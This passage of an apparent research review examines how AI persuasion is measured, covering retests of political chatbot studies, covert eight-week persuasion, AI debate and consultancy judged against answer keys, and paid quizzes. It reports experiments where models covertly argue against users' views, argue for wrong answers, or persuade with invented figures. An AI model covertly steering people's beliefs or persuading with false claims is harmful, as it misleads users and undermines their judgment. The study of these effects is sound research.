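| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Both columns of effects come from the same retested conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please researchers. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it applies much less to the 11 points that disappeared, which could have come from politeness, arguments people later forgot, or opinions that changed again when people heard the other side.

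Nearly a third of participants didn't return for the retest. If all of them had gone back to their original views, the AI's remaining effect, averaged over all participants, would be about 1.3 points. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and people who had talked with a human, so dropout is unlikely to explain the AI's 1.5-point advantage at the retest.

Hackenburg and colleagues also considered whether the AI's long, rapid messages had persuaded people by leaving them little time to think of objections. If so, and if careful thought makes changes last, the AI's effect should have lost a larger share than the humans' did. It didn't, but the shares are too uncertain for this comparison to provide much evidence. Even if we treat the immediate effects as exact, the interval for the share lost is about 3% to 26% for the AI and −15% to 26% for the humans.

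The shares of the effect remaining after one month and after ten also suggest that decay slows down. About a seventh remained after ten months, whereas a loss of 60% every month would have left almost nothing. The two sets of experiments used different models, issues and participants, so their results don't form a single curve, but they are consistent with most of the loss happening early and a small part of the effect lasting.

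### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that supported one of two leading candidates. In the American experiment, people rated their preference from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, before and after about eight minutes of conversation. The immediate shifts were a little over 2 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

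Lin and colleagues retested only the American voters, more than a month later. Their study therefore doesn't show how long the much larger effects in Canada and Poland lasted, and applying the American persistence estimate to them would be a mistake.

When Lin and colleagues compared the two American groups at the retest, the difference in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and not statistically significant. With an immediate effect of only a few points, a quarter of it is less than one point, which their follow-up was too small to detect reliably. They had expected this problem and planned a different analysis, which uses each person's own change:

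later rating − first rating = a + b × (second rating − first rating) + c × first rating + error

They interpret b as the share of the immediate change that lasted. They estimate it at 0.34 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.44) and conclude that slightly more than a third of the effect persisted.

This method has a serious weakness, because b can be well above zero even if the conversation did nothing. Adding the first rating to both sides turns the equation into a prediction of the later rating from the first two:

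later rating = a + b × second rating + (1 − b + c) × first rating + error

If the conversation had no effect, the first and second ratings would be equally noisy readings of the same opinion, so the best prediction of the third rating would weight them equally. If every pair of ratings correlated at 0.8, b would be 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.44, which is higher than the value Lin and colleagues found. Their simulations recover the correct share every time, but in those simulations the first two ratings differ only because of the conversation, whereas real ratings also differ because people are inconsistent.

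The same weakness affects their check for dropouts. About 16% of participants didn't return, and assuming they had gone back to their first ratings reduced b to 0.25. If the dropouts had been like everyone else, b would have fallen only to about 0.29, so the people who left had probably given more changeable ratings.

The results for stated voting intentions are even less consistent. Immediately after the conversation, people whose chatbot supported Harris were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people whose chatbot supported Trump. A month later the difference was 2.97 points. The corresponding figures for voting for Trump were 2.22 and 0.04. Since the two outcomes largely mirror each other, noise is the likelier explanation for why one effect appears to last and the other to disappear. The American retest is compatible with a quarter or a third of the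 effect surviving, but it is weak evidence that any of it did.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these studies put people into a conversation meant to persuade them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which recent models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. But people may rarely have such conversations in ordinary life, and retesting survey participants can't show how often they would.

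In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

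Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues describe these as equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people choosing a side on a question with two possible answers. Those figures aren't comparable with points on a rating scale. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points out of 100, the open conversation's effect is 9 points, close to the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' British studies, and the covert effect is less than 1 point.

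The difference could have several causes. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so some people may have received few or none of its arguments. The result estimates the effect of having such a chatbot, and a covert argument might work much better on someone who receives it. Participants in the open conversation also knew which position the chatbot was arguing for, which leaves more room for demand effects.

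Timing also matters, because an opinion recorded just after an open conversation reflects the conversation's effect at its strongest, while some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old by the end of the study. In the British experiments, well over half of GPT-4o's effect was gone after a month. But even a third of the 0.36 would be more than three times the covert effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is a fair criticism of predictions that apply an effect from a survey to a whole electorate, but it doesn't undermine the experiments as measurements of how a conversation affects the people who have one. The result also covers only one policy and one chatbot design, and covert persuasion would have more opportunities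 on subjects that people discuss with chatbots more often.

### Lasting beliefs and good reasons

A change of mind can last even if the person had no good reason for it. Suppose the participant who lowered their rating of a claim about a tax cut from 80 to 60 did so because the chatbot invented an employment figure. Six months later they still say 60, because the false figure was memorable. Another participant saw real figures, forgot them within a few weeks and drifted back to 80. Judged by a retest, the first conversation would be the greater success, even though the argument in the second was sound.

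People in the 2026 British experiments seem to have had little ability to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted the immediate effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

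Someone who couldn't spot a false figure during the conversation has no obvious reason to forget it faster than a true one, though some people may check the claims later. The shifts in the choice-blindness experiments also partly lasted without any argument.

Decay is just as hard to interpret. A participant may return to 80 because the chatbot's argument was bad and they noticed its flaws. They may also have forgotten a good argument, or reasonably moved back after reading stronger evidence on the other side. The policy opinions in these experiments probably rest on many considerations, and one conversation covers only a few. This might be why they drifted back further than the conspiracy beliefs did, although nobody has tested the two kinds of belief side by side over the same period.

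For a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to hear accurate or inaccurate arguments for the same position and retest them a month later, before any correction. They have good reason not to do this, because it would leave people misinformed for a month. They could instead use existing retests to compare conversations in which the AI happened to make more or fewer false claims. This comparison is weaker because accurate and inaccurate conversations also differ in other ways, including which model was used and how many claims it made.

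People can also keep a belief after forgetting where it came from. That is often sensible, since nobody can remember the evidence for everything they think. But if the chatbot's employment figure turns out to be invented, a participant who has forgotten the figure and remembers only that the tax cut probably didn't work won't know to reconsider.

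## Debate experiments scored against known answers

A known-answer design tests whether a belief is true, while a retest can show only that it lasted. Researchers ask questions with established answers. A judge picks one of two answers and says how confident they are, reads a debate or questions a consultant, and then answers the same question again. The researchers compare the judge's first and second answers with a key.

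These experiments score judges against known answers, and someone is often arguing for the wrong one, so a judge whose belief doesn't change may have done well.

### How researchers score a judge

Suppose 100 judges answer a question and 60 are right. After a debate, 18 of the 40 who were wrong switch to the right answer, and 9 of the 60 who were right switch to the wrong one. Now 69 are right. The accuracy gain, the percentage right after the debate minus the percentage right before, is 9 points.

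The 18 changes are beneficial switches and the 9 are harmful switches. The accuracy gain is the difference between them, so it doesn't show how many judges changed their minds. The gain would also have been 9 points if 9 judges had switched to the right answer and none had switched away from it.

Some papers give switches as a percentage of all judges, here 18% and 9%. Others give them as a percentage of the judges who could have made that switch, here 45% (18 of 40) and 15% (9 of 60). If a is the share of judges who start out right, b the share of wrong answers that judges correct, and h the share of right answers that they abandon, then

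accuracy gain = (1 − a) × b − a × h

With the figures above, this is 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. A group of judges who mostly start out right has more right answers to lose, so the same arguments can raise accuracy in one group and lower it in another.

The truth-aligned confidence shift also uses the judge's stated confidence. It counts confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, then subtracts the earlier score from the later one. A judge who goes from 60% confidence in the wrong answer to 70% confidence in the right one scores 70 − (−60) = 130. A judge who keeps the wrong answer but drops from 80% to 50% confidence scores −50 − (−80) = 30, although their accuracy hasn't changed.

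The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities were from what turned out to be true. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability a judge gave their answer and x is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If a judge gives ten answers with 90% confidence and six are right, the score is

(6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33

The same judge would have scored 0.24 by saying 60% each time. A judge who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25. The overconfident judge does worse than that, despite being right more often than not.

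### Stories the judge can't read

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate hard reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns. The debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

Michael and colleagues had more success with their debates about science-fiction stories hidden from the judge. The debaters were experienced, most of them from a university debating team, and the judge could prolong the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but made language models the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and the researchers used the one it rated most persuasive.

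| Experiment | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Right without help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 60% in the table comes from a separate experiment in which people answered a different set of questions without a transcript. It isn't a "before" score, so the 28-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much the debates helped.

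Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In the British political experiments, where people heard only one side, changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Persuasiveness may help in debate because an opponent can expose false claims.

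Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for every time they prolonged the session. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1. Giving the right answer 95% scores −0.07, but giving it 5% scores −4.3, so a few confident mistakes greatly lower a judge's average. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, but they would have scored better by always saying 50% and stopping at once.

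Hiding the story helps an experiment because judges can't know the answer beforehand and debaters can show them quotations that software has checked against the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without these checks, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. But the gap in knowledge is artificial, and much of what judges gained may have come from seeing passages that the researchers had withheld.

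Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but where there was no hidden text, it was little or no better than having the judge model answer alone. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

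### Debating claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

The judges assessed 121 claims, such as whether home-made cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The researchers assigned the consultant to argue either the true or the false side. Judges could ask questions, and at the end they answered again and explained their decision. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448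 with a consultant.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The 15.2% improvement that Rahman and colleagues describe for mainstream judges is the difference between those judges' final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, about as much as it raised the sceptics'. Among sceptics, final accuracy differed by 4.7 points between the two procedures, which was not statistically significant. A test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's prior beliefs was also inconclusive.

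The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't randomised. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, these judges had also practised on similar claims. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the full group's before the consultancies, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

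The accuracy gain within the debate sessions is harder to dismiss. The sessions had no control group that reconsidered its answers without a debate, but careless second answers would have lowered accuracy from 63% towards 50%, and it rose instead.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. Debate raised truth-aligned confidence by 15.3 points among mainstream judges and 14.6 among sceptics, while consultancy lowered it by 12.6 points among mainstream judges and raised it by 6.9 among sceptics. With debate, the Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. With consultancy, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

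The confidence scale may be part of the reason. With two possible answers, a person who is guessing has a 50% chance of being right, but may well rate their confidence at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. If researchers treat the 10 as a probability, they will conclude that the person thinks the other answer is 90% likely. Michael and colleagues avoided this by asking judges to divide 100% between the two answers.

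### A consultant who often changes minds and lowers accuracy

The results for consultancy show why counting changed minds can mislead.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 14 |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 17 |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 62 |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 71 |

The consultant disagreed with the judge in 223 sessions and changed the judge's answer in about 133 of them, or 60%, which a persuasion study would report as a large effect. Of those switches, 62 were to the right answer and 71 were to the wrong one, so right answers fell from 140 to 131, and accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%.

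The judges gave in more often to consultants who were right (75%) than to those who were wrong (51%). Accuracy still fell because most judges had started out right, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong. At the same two rates, accuracy would have risen if fewer than about 60% of the judges had started out right. Researchers partly determine that share when they choose the questions.

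Experimenters also decide how often the consultant is right. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time after sessions with a consultant who argued for the right answer, but only 37% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. If judges behaved the same way with a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly about 79% of the time, compared with 70% after debate. Judges would be equally accurate under the two procedures if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

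*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) argues that a person asking one chatbot for advice is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. Kenton and colleagues accept that a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably a weak baseline for debate. Using such a consultant is a reasonable way to test what happens when an adviser can't be trusted, but it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary chatbot advice misleads people. People might also check advice less carefully once they learned that their adviser was usually right.

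### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) wanted judges with weaker opinions, so they chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. They report 507 human judgments from five experiments, but the samples they list add up to 493.

In the experiment on supersonic aircraft, for example, participants first said whether such aircraft had ever been developed. Those who answered correctly counted as "grounded" and those who answered incorrectly as "erroneous". Each participant then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s, one consistent with the belief that supersonic airliners existed and the other with the belief that they didn't. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and the participant made the same choice again. Each participant judged only one debate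 or consultancy.

| Procedure | Judges | Accuracy | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 |

After the debate, 19 judges had switched to the right statement and 4 had switched away from it. The gain was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Erroneous judges improved from 20.0% to 44.4% and grounded judges from 61.7% to 70.2%, though neither change was significant on its own.

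Debate judges' initial accuracy was well below 50%, so switching answers at random would have raised it. If the 23 people who changed their answers had been a random selection of judges, 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 away from it, for a gain of about 4 points. The actual split of 19 to 4 is much more lopsided, but random switching probably still accounts for some of the 16-point gain.

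The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate, but with groups this small, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 24 points. Consultancy clearly made participants more confident, by 16 points, while their accuracy fell slightly. A researcher who asked them whether the conversation had made things clearer might therefore have preferred consultancy.

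Working out the share of wrong answers corrected and right answers lost shows something that the overall gains hide.

| Experiment | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
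| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both experiments, consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, corrected wrong answers at least as often as debate did. Debate did better because far fewer judges abandoned right answers. This makes sense, since in a debate someone always defends the answer the judge started with.

### Did judges learn anything beyond the answer?

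A judge who reads that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights might choose that statement as the answer without changing their mind about whether supersonic airliners existed. Carro and colleagues therefore gave another 89 people a debate on one question and then tested them on a different question about the same subject. After the debate on flight bans, for instance, the follow-up question was whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

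These judges were right 50.6% of the time on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the new question after it. The 95% interval for the later figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the judges may have done no better than guessing. The rise is also hard to interpret because the two questions might differ in difficulty.

Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as when judges answered the original question again. But the interval for the difference between those two groups runs from about −15 to +13 points, so the new question could have removed most of debate's benefit without the experiment detecting it. The test is still a good one and worth repeating on a larger scale.

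The other experiments added discussion between judges. In one, the accuracy of 127 people rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, but the gain wasn't significant after adjustment. They then discussed the question in small groups. Their accuracy was 62.2% afterward, although their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 during the discussion. When 105 people discussed the question with two language models instead, their accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion, but neither rise was significant.

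Combining judges' answers without letting them talk to each other worked better. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to confident votes. The accuracy of the groups' verdicts rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The method is useful for getting better verdicts, but a group's vote doesn't measure what any one member believes.

### Models as judges

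Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from language models, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

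The researchers created false beliefs by instructing models to hold them. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate when it was assigned a false belief, compared with a rise from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was assigned a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if given strong enough reasons. A model that doesn't change its answer may just be giving more weight to the first instruction than the second.

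Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These imitation judges reached up to 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. They agreed with the people they imitated on 66% of claims, but two unrelated judges with those accuracy rates would agree on about 61% because both would often be right about the same claims. The imitations may help find correct answers, but they are a poor substitute for measuring how particular people change their minds.

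### Who wrote the key?

Wrong or ambiguous official answers make accuracy scores less reliable. Michael and colleagues took their questions from an existing reading test and asked debaters after each session whether the official answer was correct. Debaters called it completely ambiguous 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time. The researchers estimate that even a perfect reader would have scored about 92.5%.

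Judges were told to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. If a question was badly written, they had to guess what its writer was thinking. They could also be marked wrong for noticing a real mistake in the answer key.

Rahman and colleagues took their answer key from Check-COVID, a collection of claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements, using sources such as NASA for the true ones, and had no experts check them. The Check-COVID key is the stronger of the two, although evidence about a new disease changes. Rahman and colleagues tried to remove claims whose answers depended on when someone asked.

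One example of this risk is their false statement that in the 1970s the United States publicly funded exploratory research on supersonic airliners and later abandoned the idea as unviable. The American government did fund development of a supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, until Congress ended the funding in 1971. The statement may still be wrong about the reasons, but a judge who knew this history could reasonably have chosen it.

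A few flawed questions would have little effect on a comparison between debate and consultancy if both used the same questions. They matter more when researchers report an accuracy rate or count a particular person's change of answer as harmful.

### Being right for a bad reason

Judges can also find the right answer without following the arguments. In these experiments they know that someone may be arguing for a wrong answer, so they can look for signs of lying. Michael and colleagues hid the timing from judges after noticing that debaters with the wrong answer tended to take longer.

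When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could tell which side it had been given. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when arguing for the wrong answer, so the researchers had to revise the instructions to reduce this.

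In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues supplied reliable sources for the true side of each claim and misinformation sources for the false side. The models cited these sources in their arguments, so a judge could have done well by siding with whoever cited the more respectable websites, without understanding the subject. This rule is sensible in everyday life, but it would fail against a debater who quoted respectable sources selectively.

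Accuracy scores don't distinguish between these judges. Researchers could ask them for their reasons, as Rahman and colleagues did, but people's explanations of their own judgments are unreliable. Reading the transcripts helps more. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of mistaken verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of mistaken verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues did a similar analysis, but both studies covered only wrong verdicts. Finding out how often judges are right for bad reasons would require analyzing correct verdicts in the same way.

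The ban on outside help is another artificial feature. Carro and colleagues told participants not to use the internet, books or chatbots, because they might have looked up the answer. In ordinary life, looking something up is often the best response to a persuasive argument. These experiments measure how well people judge arguments without looking anything up.

### Debates over questions without a key

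Many important disagreements are about what people ought to do, and researchers have no agreed answer key for these questions. Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions. A quotation or a figure can often settle a factual dispute, but two people in a moral dispute may accept all the same facts and still disagree about which matter more.

For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) started with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four language models for their views several times, in different words, and kept the 145 items on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, or acted as consultants, in front of a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

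Without a key, the researchers couldn't calculate accuracy, harmful switches or a Brier score. They could measure how often each side won, and used the wins to calculate Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. The chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A debater rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time. The rating measures how persuasive a debater is to this judge, and a debater could earn a high one with bad arguments.

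The models won more often when they defended a position that matched their earlier answers. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge, also a language model, shared many of the debaters' moral views, so debaters defending their own views were often arguing for something the judge already accepted. Measuring the judge's view before each debate would help separate these explanations.

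Models won more often when arguing for their own view, but when GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer those against that view, especially for clarity and relevance. Language models judged both persuasiveness and quality, so the mismatch doesn't show which measure was wrong.

Before some of the debates, the researchers also told the models that the judge would probably disagree with them, then let the models choose a side. The models tended to pick the side they expected the judge to favour. If the questions had been factual, the researchers could have used an answer key to check whether this choice led to wrong verdicts. Without one, they could show only that the models adapted to their audience.

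Some faults in a verdict can be detected without an answer key. When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage. Some of that advantage may be legitimate, because the second speaker could answer what the first had just argued. A cleaner test keeps every argument the same and swaps only the order in which the judge sees the two sides. Khan and colleagues did this on reading questions and found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.

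Researchers could run the same test on moral questions with human judges by randomizing which side each person reads first. If the order changes the average verdict, something other than the arguments is influencing people. If it doesn't, they may still share a mistake unrelated to order. The 2025 experiment had no human judges, so it doesn't show how debate changes people's moral beliefs or whether the change would benefit them.

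## Choices and answers with something at stake

An answer key can show whether a person's final answer is right, but not whether it is sincere. People usually have nothing at stake when they give a rating or verdict, so they can use it for purposes other than reporting what they believe. Someone who supports the government may rate the claim about its tax cut at 80 out of loyalty, while privately thinking 60 is closer. Someone else may drop to 60 because the chatbot was friendly and had made a lot of effort. Some researchers therefore give people something to lose by answering insincerely, or look at what they do after the conversation.

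Stating an intention requires the least of participants. Those in the conspiracy experiments could say they meant to unfollow someone without doing it. Signing a real petition takes a few minutes and usually a name and an email address. In a quiz that pays for correct answers, a wrong answer costs money or a chance of it, and a donation costs whatever the person gives. Actions that require more of people aren't always better evidence of belief. People donate for many reasons, whereas a paid quiz gives them a strong reason to pick the answer they think is true.

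### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by stating the probability they really hold. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that a claim is true, but would like to say 80 out of loyalty. Researchers offer

payment = £10 × [1 − (r − x)²]

where r is the probability the participant reports, and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer.

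| Report | Payment if true | Payment if false | Average, given a real belief of 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | £7.50 | £7.50 | £7.50 |
| 60% | £8.40 | £6.40 | £7.60 |
| 80% | £9.60 | £3.60 | £7.20 |
| 100% | £10.00 | £0.00 | £6.00 |

A participant who believes 60 but reports 80 earns 40p less on average than by reporting 60. In general, someone who believes b and reports r expects to earn £10 × (r − b)² less than by reporting b, so participants maximise their expected earnings by reporting what they believe.

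Some ways of paying for accuracy encourage people to exaggerate. If researchers paid £10 multiplied by the probability that a participant gave to the right answer, someone who was 60% sure of one of two answers would earn £5.20 on average by reporting 60% and £6 by reporting 100%.

Even under a proper scoring rule, a small lie costs little. Shading an answer by 5 points costs 2.5p on average here, which a loyal participant might be willing to pay. The formula also works only if people want to maximise their average earnings. A cautious participant might say 50 to be sure of £7.50, and the researcher would conclude that they had no idea.

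Researchers can pay people for accurate answers only if they can find out what the correct answer is. They can look up the answer to a trivia question, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. They can't do either for a statement like "Britain should keep the monarchy", so paying for accuracy doesn't work for most of the opinions in political persuasion studies.

Paying participants for correct answers is also difficult when the facts are contested. If researchers ask a panel of economists to settle whether a tax cut raised employment, participants earn most by predicting what the panel will say. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory and thinks the experts are part of it could earn the money by giving the official answer, without changing their belief.

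### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid both the quiz takers and the people who tried to persuade them in conversation. They randomly assigned 1,242 Americans to be quiz takers (888) or persuaders (354). Each quiz taker answered ten questions with two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia, some offered an invented name as the wrong answer, and some asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

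Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Quiz takers | Correct answers | Difference from working alone (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
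| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| Human argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude shifted people's answers more than the human persuaders did, both toward and away from the correct ones. The gains and losses in accuracy roughly canceled out, so measuring only overall accuracy would have shown almost no effect.

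The comparison with people working alone is flawed because quiz takers with a persuader had to spend at least two minutes on each question, while those working alone could move on after 20 seconds. Extra time to think may explain part of the gain when persuaders argued for the right answer, but it can't explain the loss when they argued for the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues gave £10 bonuses to the 50 most accurate of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader, and to 25 of the 180 who worked alone. This isn't a proper scoring rule, but when people only have to choose between two answers, a prize for high scores is normally enough to make them choose the one they think is more likely to be right. Giving in to a persuader out of politeness would have lowered their chance of a bonus, though the average stake for people with a persuader was only about 7p a question.

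Confidence had no effect on the bonus, and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, was worse among people who talked with Claude. People working alone were 66.5% confident on average and right 70.2% of the time. People who talked with Claude were 78.9% confident but right only about 69% of the time across all their questions. Some people may say 0 when they are guessing between two answers, so the close match among those working alone may be partly luck. That is less likely to explain why people who talked with Claude were 12 points more confident but no more accurate.

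Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank during the quiz. On the first question, quiz takers sided with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than with a human, and this lead fell by about a point with each further question. The fall came mostly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers may have noticed Claude arguing for a wrong answer on a question they knew, and trusted it less afterwards. Human persuaders, who also lied half the time, lost no influence.

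In a follow-up with 559 people, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracies, and used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader. People working alone answered 75.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

### Canvassers and real donations

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary members of the public, who wrote about 14 words per question compared with Claude's 70. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger persuaders for the British experiments whose participants were retested up to ten months later. These persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from the world championships, and professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could research their issues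 in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

AI still shifted opinion ratings 5.9 points more than the canvassers, who shifted them 6.9 points compared with a neutral chat. Coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly human speed and message length, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of ratings. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children.

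People who had talked with Claude gave 17.2p more than the control group (95% interval 11.3p to 23.1p), and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.4p more (0.0p to 12.8p). Claude's effect was about 2.7 times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero. The 10.8p difference between the two effects is more certain (6.4p to 15.1p), though it may not apply to street fundraising, where canvassers can use their voices and faces.

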